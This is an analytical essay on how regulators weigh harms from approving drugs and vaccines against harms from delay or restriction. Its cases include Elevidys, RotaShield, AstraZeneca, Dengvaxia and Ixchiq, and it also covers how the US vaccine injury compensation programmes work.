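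In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when newspapers and television covered the disease more, and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. This is hard to explain if officials worry only about harmful approvals. It also means that patients may wait longer because they lack a wealthy organisation to represent them, regardless of how much they need the drug.

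Congress has also made delay more visible by setting deadlines. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency commits to finishing most of them on time. Congress and companies can easily see a missed deadline, even if nobody can name a patient who died because of it.

Deadlines may have made some approvals worse. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals cluster just before the deadline, and that drugs approved then were more likely to need severe warnings or leave the market for safety reasons. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a similar result that Carpenter reported in 2008. Of 97 drugs approved within two months before a deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

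That is about 14 drugs in one group and seven in the other, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But reviewers may take longest over drugs whose safety is already in doubt, so these would cluster near the deadline even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter himself said it was impossible to point to any one drug and say that two more months would have made the difference. The figures also leave out the patients who benefited from getting the other 83 drugs on time. They do show that the FDA responds to pressure to be quick, and that this pressure may do harm.

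### Elevidys

In a recent case, some patients died from a treatment that others wanted. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, almost always in boys, and usually kills them by early adulthood. Elevidys, a gene therapy made by the American company Sarepta, gives muscle cells instructions for making a shortened form of the protein they lack. The FDA granted it accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds in 2023 because treated boys made the shortened protein. In 2024 the agency extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, although a larger trial had failed to meet its main goal. Both times, a senior official overruled reviewers who doubted the evidence.

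In March and June 2025, Sarepta reported that two teenage boys had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Both had already lost the ability to walk. In July, after news that a man had died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta at first refused, then agreed to a pause.

Many families objected because their sons were losing muscle that no later treatment could restore, and some would soon become too weak to qualify. Conservative commentators attacked Prasad, whose FDA centre regulated gene therapies. Within about a week of the pause, the FDA said shipments could resume for boys who could still walk. Prasad left the agency the next day, though he returned less than two weeks later.

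In November 2025, the FDA restricted Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk, and added a warning of fatal liver failure in its most prominent format. Boys who cannot walk could no longer get the drug outside trials. Sarepta planned to test whether an additional drug could protect their livers.

The case is a clear exception to Friedman's rule. Although the drug's victims were identifiable, officials still came under intense pressure to let treatment continue, because the boys waiting for it were identifiable too. The families may still have been wrong about the drug, since even a small risk of fatal liver failure is too high if Elevidys does little to slow the disease. The danger here may have been too much pressure to approve a treatment rather than too little.

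### Which products does the claim fit?

Schmidt could not make his complaint today, because members of Congress have asked about the growing share of drugs the FDA turns down on first review (*US FDA's Rising First-Cycle Complete Response Rate Draws Congress' Attention*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet). The campaign group Public Citizen counts about 20 rejections or refusals of rare-disease drugs in the eight months to March 2026. In July 2026, a member of Congress criticised the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

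Members of Congress also still attack approvals. In April 2026, Representative Auchincloss's office (2026) accused the FDA of using a fast-track programme to favour companies with political connections. Roll Call's *Top-down approach has Congress AWOL on FDA, experts say* (2026) describes Democrats who want to investigate such quick approvals and Republicans who object to the rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. Whether politicians complain about harmful approvals or delays now seems to depend partly on who is in power and which product is in question.

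The claim that regulators are blamed more for harmful approvals than for delay is weakest for fatal diseases with organised patients and no good treatment. These patients know what they are waiting for, and many would accept a considerable risk to get it. They may even persuade the FDA to approve drugs that do not work.

The claim that regulators are blamed more for harmful approvals than for delay holds up better for a new drug that treats a mild condition with several existing treatments. Few people will campaign for another treatment, and any deaths the drug causes will look inexcusable. But blaming the FDA more for approving such a drug than for delaying it does little harm, because a strict standard is usually right when patients have little to gain.

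One-sided blame probably does the most damage with drugs that prevent deaths among people who don't know they are in danger. If a heart drug that could save thousands of people a year is delayed, those people don't know beforehand that they will need it, and their families don't learn afterwards that it could have saved them. That may be why the FDA could go four years without approving a heart drug before managers acted. Drugs that companies never develop because approval would cost too much have even fewer defenders, since nobody can say whom they would have helped. The people a vaccine would save are also hard to identify, and the deaths it causes attract more attention because healthy people take it.

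## What happened when vaccines with rare fatal side effects were restricted?

Health officials have restricted several vaccines after learning that they could kill or seriously injure a few recipients. Whether a restriction saves lives depends on how dangerous the vaccine is, how many people the disease would kill without it, and whether people can get something safer in time. Officials have also argued that restrictions protect public trust in vaccines generally, a claim researchers were able to study in 2021.

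### RotaShield in rich and poor countries

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children and can kill them through dehydration. Before vaccines existed, it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year worldwide, most of them in low-income countries, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. In August 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine. It had prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases in trials, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. A few vaccinated infants in those trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. These cases were too few to show that the vaccine was responsible, but officials asked doctors to watch for more.

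By July 1999, the US reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, and officials suspended its use. The suspension did little harm at first, because rotavirus in the United States spreads mainly in winter. By the time the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October, doctors had confirmed 101 cases. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives the later estimate of the risk as about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

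*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent because rotavirus killed only 20 to 60 children a year in the United States. A count of deaths does not clearly support this. Vaccinating all of the roughly four million infants born there each year would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions. If treatment saved 99% of the infants with obstructions, four would have died, while a vaccine that prevented 80% of rotavirus deaths would have saved 16 to 48 children. The 400 emergencies matter too, but rotavirus hospitalized tens of thousands of American children every year, and no other rotavirus vaccine reached the American market until 2006.

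The case for using RotaShield was far stronger in poor countries. Worldwide, rotavirus killed roughly 2,700 to 4,600 children for every million births, and the rate was higher where few families could reach a hospital. Oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries, but even if RotaShield had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 1,350 to 2,300 children per million. It would also have caused about 100 bowel obstructions, which kill up to 25% of patients in developing countries, according to *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*, so up to 25 children would have died. Even if all 100 had died, the vaccine would have saved at least 13 children for each death it caused.

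Poor countries did not use RotaShield. It was sold only in the United States, and once American officials stopped recommending it, the manufacturer withdrew it everywhere. A health minister in a poor country would also have had to explain why a vaccine that Americans considered too dangerous was good enough for local children. The minister could have given the good answer that the disease was much more dangerous to those children, but this would have been hard to say after the first death from the vaccine.

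*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* suggests that the failure to test and use the rotavirus vaccine in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths over the following decade. The toll could be that high only under generous assumptions. If rotavirus killed 3.5 to 5.9 million children in ten years, a vaccine that was 50% effective would have saved 1.8 to 3 million if every child had received it from the start, and 600,000 to 1 million if a third had.

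The withdrawal also changed how companies tested the next rotavirus vaccines. The two main successors, Rotarix and RotaTeq, each went through trials with more than 60,000 infants before approval. The trials found no link with intussusception, but later monitoring did. *Current and new rotavirus vaccines* puts the added risk at one to six cases per 100,000 infants, compared with about ten for RotaShield. Many countries have kept using the newer vaccines.

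### The AstraZeneca vaccine for people in their twenties

In March 2021, European doctors reported that some people developed unusual blood clots together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, after receiving the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. By 16 March, 17 European Union countries had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, said the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries soon resumed using it. In April, EMA (2021) estimated the risk of these clots at 1 in 100,000.

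The balance of benefit and harm differed greatly from the average at some ages. Younger people seemed to be at greater risk from the vaccine and were in much less danger from COVID-19. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) set out the balance for each age group in Britain. It assumed that the vaccine prevented 80% of admissions to intensive care and counted the benefit over 16 weeks. It estimated that vaccinating 100,000 people aged 20 to 29 would cause 1.1 serious clots, whatever the infection rate. It would prevent 0.8 intensive-care admissions at the infection rate of March 2021, 2.2 at February's rate and 6.9 at the peak of the winter wave.

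These figures compare clots with intensive-care admissions, so converting them to deaths requires a fatality rate for each. The Week's *Why under-40s will be offered alternative to Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* reported that by May 2021, British officials had recorded 242 clotting cases, 49 of them fatal, after about 28.5 million doses. At that fatality rate of about 20%, clots would kill 0.22 per 100,000 vaccinated people in their twenties. For COVID-19, the table uses an assumed fatality rate of 15% among intensive-care patients of this age.

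| Infection rate | Admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clots caused | Clot deaths caused | Deaths prevented for each one caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (March 2021) | 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Medium (February 2021) | 2.2 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| High (winter peak) | 6.9 | 1.04 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

At the low rate, the vaccine would have killed about twice as many people in their twenties as it saved. At the high rate, it would have saved between four and five for each one it killed. The result at the low rate is sensitive to the assumption that 15% of intensive-care patients would have died. If 28% had died, the vaccine would have saved as many people as it killed. At the high rate, it would have saved more people than it killed even if only 4% of intensive-care patients had died.

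Some newspapers misunderstood why the balance of risk and benefit changed. Full Fact's *The risk of vaccination does not rise when Covid-19 becomes scarcer* (2021) explained that a young person's risk of a clot from the vaccine stays the same when infections become rarer, but the benefit falls. The clot risk comes all at once, while protection continues for months, during which infections may rise again. The figures also leave out the people whom a vaccinated 25-year-old would otherwise have infected.

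### Waiting for a different vaccine

Most young adults in Britain could turn down the AstraZeneca vaccine and wait for one made by Pfizer or Moderna, which did not cause these clots. Those vaccines can inflame the heart, but that side effect is usually much less dangerous. The choice therefore depended on how long someone could safely wait.

Suppose a clot is as serious as an admission to intensive care. Among 100,000 people in their twenties, waiting for the other vaccine would avoid 1.1 clots, but at the high infection rate each week without protection would lead to about 0.43 admissions. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if the other vaccine arrived within about two and a half weeks. The limit was eight weeks at the medium rate and 22 weeks at the low rate. People in their sixties had a much smaller clot risk, 0.2 in 100,000, and faced far more danger from the disease, so even at the low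 rate their limit was less than two days.

On 7 April, JCVI (2021), the committee that advises the British government on vaccination, said that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine if one was available. In May it extended this advice to people under 40. By then, according to the regulator MHRA, the benefits and risks were "more finely balanced for younger people". The government's *COVID-19 vaccination question and answers including under 40s* (2021) explained that infections were low enough and supplies good enough to make the change and still offer every adult a vaccine by the end of July.

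The choice of 40 fits the April figures quite well. At the low infection rate, people in their thirties could wait nearly five weeks before the delay did more harm than the clots, but people in their forties could wait only about ten days. A cut-off at 40 was therefore right if the switch delayed vaccination by between ten days and five weeks. The Winton Centre later marked its April illustrations as out of date because infections had fallen further and new data on clots had come in. Both changes would make longer waits worthwhile.

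Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine for everyone in April 2021. Danish officials said that infections were under control, that many of the people most at risk had already been vaccinated, and that other vaccines were on the way. The first is a good reason for young Danes, but the decision is harder to defend for older people who were still waiting. At Britain's infection rate in March, a four-week delay in vaccination would have led to 3.5 extra intensive-care admissions and prevented 0.2 clots per 100,000 people in their sixties.

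The Danish authorities had estimated the clot risk at 1 in 40,000, more than ten times the British figure for that age group. At that risk, the same delay would have avoided 2.5 clots, making the comparison fairly close. But the Danish estimate was based on very few cases, and many of those vaccinated so far were health workers of working age. The head of the Danish Health Authority said he would have used the vaccine in a worse epidemic, so even Denmark's decision depended on the infection rate, not on a rule against causing deaths.

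The United States never approved the AstraZeneca vaccine but had a similar problem with the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) vaccine. On 13 April 2021, officials recommended pausing its use after six reports of clots in the veins of the brain (*Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*). They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would cause about seven clotting cases and prevent 56 intensive-care admissions and six deaths. If about 15% of the clotting cases were fatal, the vaccine would save about six women for each one it killed.

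That comparison was between the Janssen vaccine and no vaccine. Pfizer and Moderna doses soon became plentiful in the United States, so the Janssen vaccine had to be compared with them instead. In December 2021, the CDC recommended the other two over it, and in May 2022 the FDA limited it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. By then the FDA had confirmed 60 clotting cases, nine of them fatal. The vaccine's risk had not increased since the pause, but people had less reason to accept that risk when they could easily get another vaccine.

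### Live polio vaccine after polio had gone

In the United States, the live virus in the oral polio vaccine paralysed a recipient or someone close to them about once for every 2.4 million doses. The vaccine helped to eliminate the natural virus, which nobody caught within the country after 1979. For the next 20 years, the vaccine caused nearly all American polio cases, about eight a year.

An injected vaccine made from killed virus also protected people but carried no such risk. Stopping vaccination altogether would have been dangerous, since travellers could bring the virus back. The United States replaced the oral vaccine with the injected one between 1997 and 2000. In 1996, Mark Miller and colleagues had estimated that the change would cost about $3 million for each case of paralysis it prevented. That was expensive, but American regulators often required companies to spend several million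 dollars to prevent one death.

The 20-year delay is harder to justify than the switch. A killed-virus vaccine had existed since 1955, although an improved version became available in the United States only in the late 1980s. Officials had worried that killed-virus vaccine would protect communities less well, because people who receive it can still carry the virus in their gut and pass it on. That mattered less than they had feared in a country with clean water and high vaccination rates.

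The natural form of type 2 polio virus, one of three types, had not appeared anywhere since 1999. The type 2 part of the oral vaccine could now only do harm, so countries that used the vaccine removed that part in 2016. But weakened type 2 virus from earlier doses was still spreading in some places and had regained the ability to cause paralysis. Children born after the change had little protection against it, and the injected vaccine was in short supply. The resulting outbreaks in poorer countries paralysed more than 3,300 children, and experts who reviewed the change for the international polio programme called it "an unqualified failure".

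The reasoning behind the 2016 decision to withdraw type 2 vaccine depended on the vaccine virus soon disappearing. It did not, and officials had to bring the vaccine back to control the outbreaks. Unvaccinated children in Nigeria were already at risk from a virus that came from a vaccine given years earlier, and a dose of live vaccine was the best available protection.

### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

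Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. A second infection is often worse than the first, apparently because antibodies from the first can help a different strain of the virus infect cells. Dengvaxia, a vaccine made by the French company Sanofi, protects people who have already had dengue. But because it can act like a first infection, it may make the disease worse for people who catch dengue for the first time after vaccination.

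The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren with Dengvaxia in April 2016 and gave it to more than 800,000 of them. In one trial, the youngest children had already been hospitalized with dengue more often if they were vaccinated, and the dengue specialist Scott Halstead had publicly warned of the danger. In November 2017, Sanofi announced that the vaccine could lead to more severe illness in people who had never had dengue. Saranya Sridhar and colleagues published the trial figures in 2018. Among children aged nine to 16, these proportions were hospitalized with dengue over five years:

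| Earlier dengue infection | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.38% | 1.88% |
| No | 1.57% | 1.09% |

Suppose 80% of a million children have already had dengue. Vaccinating all of them would prevent about 12,000 hospital admissions and cause about 960. If nobody can tell which children have had dengue, vaccination improves each child's prospects, as the ministry's vaccine does. But a blood test can detect past infection, though not perfectly. Vaccinating only children who test positive would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. The World Health Organization recommended this approach in 2018.

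The Philippines suspended its dengue vaccination programme in December 2017 and later revoked the vaccine's licence. This protected children who had never had dengue, but it denied the vaccine to the majority, whom it would have helped. It was reasonable to stop mass vaccination that didn't test children for past infection. A permanent ban was reasonable only if the country could not organise testing. That may have been the case, since the vaccine required three doses over a year and the tests available at the time were not ideal.

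Families had learned that an injection their children had already received might be dangerous. Some of the children died, and a government legal office carried out autopsies and blamed the vaccine. In 2019, the justice department decided to prosecute the former health secretary Janette Garin, other officials and Sanofi staff for reckless imprudence resulting in homicide. By 2025, it had dropped many of the complaints because the evidence was weak.

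The trial figures show why such cases are hard to prove. In the example with a million children, about 6,180 vaccinated children would still be hospitalized with dengue, and the vaccine would have caused 960 of those admissions, or 16%. Even for a child known to have had no earlier infection, the chance that the vaccine caused the admission would be only 31%. If deaths follow the same pattern, a vaccinated child who died of dengue would probably have died without the vaccine too.

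The officials could still be to blame, because they could have been careless in starting a large programme before the warnings had been investigated, even if most of the deaths would have happened without it. The appropriate charge would be taking an unjustified risk with all 800,000 children, which investigators could examine without deciding what killed each child.

### Ixchiq in three jurisdictions

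Chikungunya is another disease spread by mosquitoes. It causes fever and joint pain that can last for months or years, and it kills fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it infects. The vaccine Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2023, mainly for travellers.

In May 2025, American officials recommended pausing the vaccine for people aged 60 and over. On 6 August they lifted the pause but strengthened the warnings. Sixteen days later the FDA suspended the vaccine's licence for everyone. FDA (2025) cited 21 hospital admissions and three deaths. It attributed one death directly to the vaccine, because a test had found the vaccine strain in the fluid around the patient's brain. It also said that no study had yet confirmed the vaccine's benefit, and that the risks outweighed the benefits in most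 plausible scenarios.

In January 2026, Valneva withdrew its US application for the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq after the FDA put further trials on hold over a newly reported serious reaction, according to Reuters' *Valneva withdraws application for standard US approval of its chikungunya shot* (2026). Britain first restricted the vaccine to people aged 18 to 59 without certain illnesses, then withdrew it. The MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026) says the vaccine's benefits no longer outweigh its risks for British travellers, who can use another vaccine, repellent and nets.

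The European Union kept the vaccine licensed. In July 2025, a month before the American suspension, its regulator decided to lift a temporary restriction on giving it to people aged 65 and over. By March 2026, the regulator had learned of serious side effects in healthy young adults as well, such as aseptic meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain (EMA, *PRAC highlights*, 2026). In June it recommended limiting the vaccine to people aged 12 and over at high risk of infection. Valneva (2026) disputes the British decision but will not appeal, since it had sold few doses in Britain. The company says that Canada and Brazil have also kept the vaccine licensed, and that more than 61,000 people have received it in a Brazilian pilot programme without any new safety problem.

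The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a tourist is much less likely to be infected than someone who lives through an epidemic. Valneva says about 187,000 doses have been given worldwide. One death among that many people would be a risk of about 1 in 190,000, and three deaths would be about 1 in 60,000. If chikungunya kills 1 in 1,000 people it infects and the vaccine always works, vaccination reduces a person's risk of death only if their chance of infection is above 0.5% (assuming one vaccine death) or 1.6% (assuming three). Few short trips carry that high a chance of infection, but an epidemic in 2005 and 2006 infected about a third of the people on the island of Réunion.

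These thresholds are rough. The three deaths were reported by August 2025, but the doses were counted more than a year later, so the real risk may be higher. Most people who had serious side effects were old or ill, and chikungunya is also most likely to kill people who are old or ill. The thresholds also leave out joint pain, which is the main thing most people would want the vaccine to prevent.

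### Which restrictions need a harm weight above 1?

The table uses the figures above to give the rough harm weight each restriction needs, which is the number of deaths or other serious harms it allows for each one it avoids. A value of 1 means the restriction reduces total harm.

| Restriction | Alternative | Harm weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield in the United States | No other vaccine until 2006 | 4 to 12 |
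| RotaShield in poor countries | No other vaccine until 2006 | 50 to 90 |
| AstraZeneca for Britons under 40, low infection rate | Another vaccine within weeks | 1 |
| AstraZeneca for people in their sixties, low infection rate | Another vaccine after four weeks | 18, on British clot figures |
| Live polio vaccine in the United States | Injected vaccine | 1 |
| Dengvaxia for children who have never had dengue | No vaccine | 1 |
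| Dengvaxia for all children, without testing | No vaccine | 12 |
| Ixchiq for short trips | Another vaccine, repellent | 1 |

The values for AstraZeneca and Dengvaxia compare clots or hospital admissions rather than deaths, and all of them would change with better data. But they vary so much that the exact figures hardly matter. People who set the harm weight at 2 or 3 would agree with those who set it at 1 about every case in the table.

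When a safer vaccine is available, officials usually do not have to weigh deaths caused by vaccination against deaths from the disease. Britain could protect young adults from both COVID-19 and the clots, and the United States could protect children from both polio and the riskier vaccine's side effects. RotaShield had no safer alternative. It also lowered each infant's own risk of dying, which makes it hard to argue that deaths from it should have counted four times as much as deaths from rotavirus.

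Uncertainty about the size of the risk was a good reason for American officials to suspend the vaccine in July 1999, when waiting did little harm. The first estimates were higher than the later ones, and a harm that had appeared within a year might have turned out worse. Uncertainty was a weaker reason for withdrawing the vaccine permanently, since researchers could have measured the risk by studying the following winter's infants, or infants in a country with many rotavirus deaths.

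### Did restrictions protect trust?

Officials often restrict a vaccine partly because people may be more willing to accept other vaccines if they see that the authorities will stop one when something goes wrong. Critics of the 2021 pauses predicted that stopping a vaccine over such a rare danger would instead frighten people away. Either effect could be larger than the direct effect on deaths, so a decision that looks wrong when only the direct effect is counted could be right overall.

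The best comparison is *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022). It compares how vaccination changed after the pause in 19 European countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and nine that did not, adjusting for vaccine supply. In the countries that paused, the share of adults who had received a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine ended up 0.52 percentage points lower, and the share who had received two doses 1.49 points lower. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

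This counts against the prediction that a pause would be disastrous, but it does not show that pauses have no effect. A range calculated from the published probability runs from a fall in first doses of about six points to a rise of about five. People in countries that carried on had also heard about the clots and their neighbours' decisions. In the spring of 2021, many people who wanted a vaccine could not get one, so some could have changed their minds without leaving any dose unused. The study left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed, so it provides little evidence about permanent withdrawals.

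Surveys found larger effects that did not last. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by four percentage points in the week after the AstraZeneca suspension, then mostly returned to its earlier level. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* reported two American surveys about the Janssen pause. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people had been rising before the pause, kept rising during it and levelled off afterwards. People who said the pause had made them less willing were also less inclined to take other COVID-19 vaccines, which suggests that many of them already had doubts.

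The trust defence requires that a pause increase vaccination, and none of these studies found that it did. But the increase would not have to be large. Suppose a one-week pause delays the vaccination of 500,000 people in their sixties. That does as much harm as leaving about 31,000 of them unvaccinated for 16 weeks. In a country with five million people that age, the pause would make up for this harm if it raised uptake by 0.6 percentage points. Jain and Lorgelly's study could not have detected a change that small in either direction.

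Preserving public trust is therefore a reasonable tie-breaker in favor of a short pause, when the delay does little harm and officials use it to investigate. It cannot justify a decision like the RotaShield withdrawal in poor countries, where so many children died each year without the vaccine that the withdrawal would have had to raise the uptake of other vaccines enormously to compensate. Nobody has shown that it raised uptake at all.

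The Philippines is the clearest example of a collapse in trust. Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. In 2019, a measles epidemic killed more than 500 people there. Measles vaccination had been declining before the Dengvaxia announcement, so the scare was not the only cause. No one can separate the effect of the suspension from the effects of the vaccine's real danger, the televised hearings and the accusations of homicide. Parents had good reason to be angry that officials had vaccinated their children before explaining the risk, and a quicker suspension would not have changed that.

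## How can institutions answer for deaths caused by a justified intervention?

A decision can be right and still leave the decision-maker owing something to the people it harmed. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a crew kept a steamship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw the ship against the dock. The court agreed that staying was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage. Similarly, the ministry may owe an investigation, an explanation and money to the families of the five children its vaccine kills.

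The comparison is inexact because the shipowner saved his own ship at the dock owner's expense, while the vaccine improved the prospects of each child who received it. Compensation seems most clearly owed when people are vaccinated mainly to protect others. But it also works as insurance. If a vaccine kills one recipient in a million, a charge of 25 cents a dose would pay $250,000 to every bereaved family. Most parents would probably think this insurance worth buying, even if they consider causing a death and allowing one equally bad.

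### Liability for a product and for its absence

Baron and Ritov observed that the American legal system held drug companies liable for harm from well-made, compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to produce vaccines. In practice, companies were often liable for a well-made vaccine only if they had failed to warn of its risks. In 1974, for example, a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award for Anita Reyes, a baby who developed polio after an oral vaccine. The vaccine had no manufacturing fault, but nobody had warned her parents of the risk.

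A family harmed by a vaccine can at least accuse its maker of a manufacturing fault or a poor warning, but a family whose child dies because no company developed a vaccine has nobody to sue. The difference is smaller for regulators, because American law generally protects officials' policy judgments from lawsuits, whether they approve a drug or delay it.

Lawsuits over vaccine injuries can also lead to more deaths from disease. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), legal costs drove some American manufacturers out of the vaccine market before 1986, and those that stayed raised their prices.

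*Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law* (Baron and Ritov, 1993) tested whether people take such effects into account. Students, retired judges, economists and others set penalties and compensation for imaginary injuries, including harm from vaccines and birth control pills. In some cases, the company paid its penalty to the government, which compensated the victim, so people could compensate the victim generously without penalizing the company heavily.

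Most people set the same penalty whether they were told that a higher one would encourage companies to make safer products or that it would make the company stop selling the product, leaving only more dangerous alternatives. They also set higher penalties when the money went directly to the victim, and the compensation they chose depended on whether people or nature had caused the injury.

These were judgments about stories, not real verdicts, and people may think a penalty has purposes other than deterrence. But a jury that ignored the effect on supply could unintentionally drive a useful vaccine off the market.

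### How the American programme works

In 1986, Congress created a no-fault programme that pays for vaccine injuries without asking whether anyone was careless. CBS News quotes its sponsor, Senator Edward Kennedy, who described injured children as "the victims of an appropriate and rational national policy". The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains the procedure, which has five main steps:

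1. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents a dose into a trust fund. According to HRSA (2025), the agency that runs the programme, the tax applies to each disease that a dose prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine costs $2.25 in tax.
2. The injured person or their family files a petition against the health secretary. Government medical staff review the records, and one of eight officials called special masters acts as the judge.
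3. The family must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the harm. An official table lists injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise, the family needs a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.
4. The fund pays $250,000 for a death. For an injury, it pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the family's lawyers even if the claim fails.
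5. The family can accept the decision and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and sue. Even then, the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

By August 2026, the programme had closed 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 of them, about half, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The fund had paid about $5 billion to petitioners and $650 million to lawyers. Claims now succeed more often. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,452 successes among 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025, or 85%. KFF suggests that one reason is the addition of shoulder injuries to the table in 2017.

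The programme has also shifted from the children Senator Kennedy described towards adults, who filed or were the subject of about 94% of petitions in Pearlman's count. Only about 5% of all petitions since 1988 have concerned a death. The $250,000 payment for a death has never risen, although American prices have roughly tripled since 1986.

About two petitions succeeded for every million doses distributed from 2006 to 2024. These payments do not measure how much harm vaccines cause, because about 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was responsible. Settlements get money to families sooner but can leave them without an official answer about what happened.

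The standard of proof can also fail when a vaccine makes a common illness slightly more common. In the earlier Dengvaxia example, the vaccine caused 960 of 6,180 hospital admissions among vaccinated children, or 16%. If nobody could tell which 960, no family could show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause, and the fund would pay nothing. If the fund presumed causation, it would pay for all 6,180. Paying every family 16% of full compensation would cost about as much as compensating the 960 cases in full, but most of the money would go to families the vaccine had not harmed.

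### Claims about COVID-19 vaccines

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines have to use a separate programme for products used in emergencies, which is much less generous.

| | Routine vaccines | Emergency products, including COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special master | Health department staff |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Deadline | Three years from first symptom, with separate limits for deaths | One year from vaccination |
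| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Source of money | Tax on vaccines | Annual government budget |

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 staff had decided 7,407 COVID-19 claims, found 109 (1.5%) eligible and paid 60. Most claims failed before anyone had settled the medical question. Staff rejected 2,944 because medical records were missing and 2,633 because the claims were filed late. Of the 1,566 claims decided on the evidence of injury and cause, staff found about 7% eligible.

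The government had encouraged people to take these vaccines and protected their makers from lawsuits. If it owes something to the people they injured, a one-year deadline is a poor reason not to pay, especially since researchers may need more than a year to recognise a rare side effect.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the routine programme corrupt and promised to overhaul it. KFF reports that he gave no evidence of corruption. In January 2026, he removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the programme, according to STAT (2026).

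That month the CDC also stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, including those against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis B. Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* (2026) warned that this could change compensation, because the programme's coverage is tied to recommendations for routine use. If a vaccine lost its coverage, injured families could no longer claim no-fault compensation, and manufacturers would lose their protection from lawsuits. A court put the schedule changes on hold in March, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026).

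Kennedy also wants the programme to cover more conditions, including autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to KFF. At $500,000 each, 10,000 successful claims would cost $5 billion, so adding a common condition that vaccines do not cause could leave too little money for people whom vaccines have injured. To add a condition to the table, however, the secretary must consult the advisory commission and allow 180 days for public comment, and opponents can challenge the change in court.

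In July 2026, the health department proposed a rule for the emergency programme on injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and treatments (CIDRAP, *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*). In October, it announced a research clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Paying for reports should reveal more real injuries, but it will also bring in more reports of illnesses that followed vaccination by coincidence.

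### Should the lack of a vaccine count too?

Suppose a polio vaccine paralyses one child, and polio paralyses another because the vaccine arrived a year late. Both children need a wheelchair and the same care. If compensation exists to meet needs, it is hard to see why only one of them should receive it.

When a vaccine is highly effective, the family of an unvaccinated child who died of the disease could show that vaccination would more likely than not have prevented the death. Many families harmed by a vaccine cannot meet that standard of proof for causation.

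The usual reply is that causing harm creates a separate duty to compensate the person harmed. Someone who breaks your window owes you a new one, even if a storm has broken your neighbour's window and your neighbour is poorer. By this reasoning, the ministry owes the first child compensation because it supplied the injection that paralysed the child. Whether this duty exists even when the ministry acted rightly depends partly on the moral case for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. The duty would give the first child an additional claim, but the second child would still need help.

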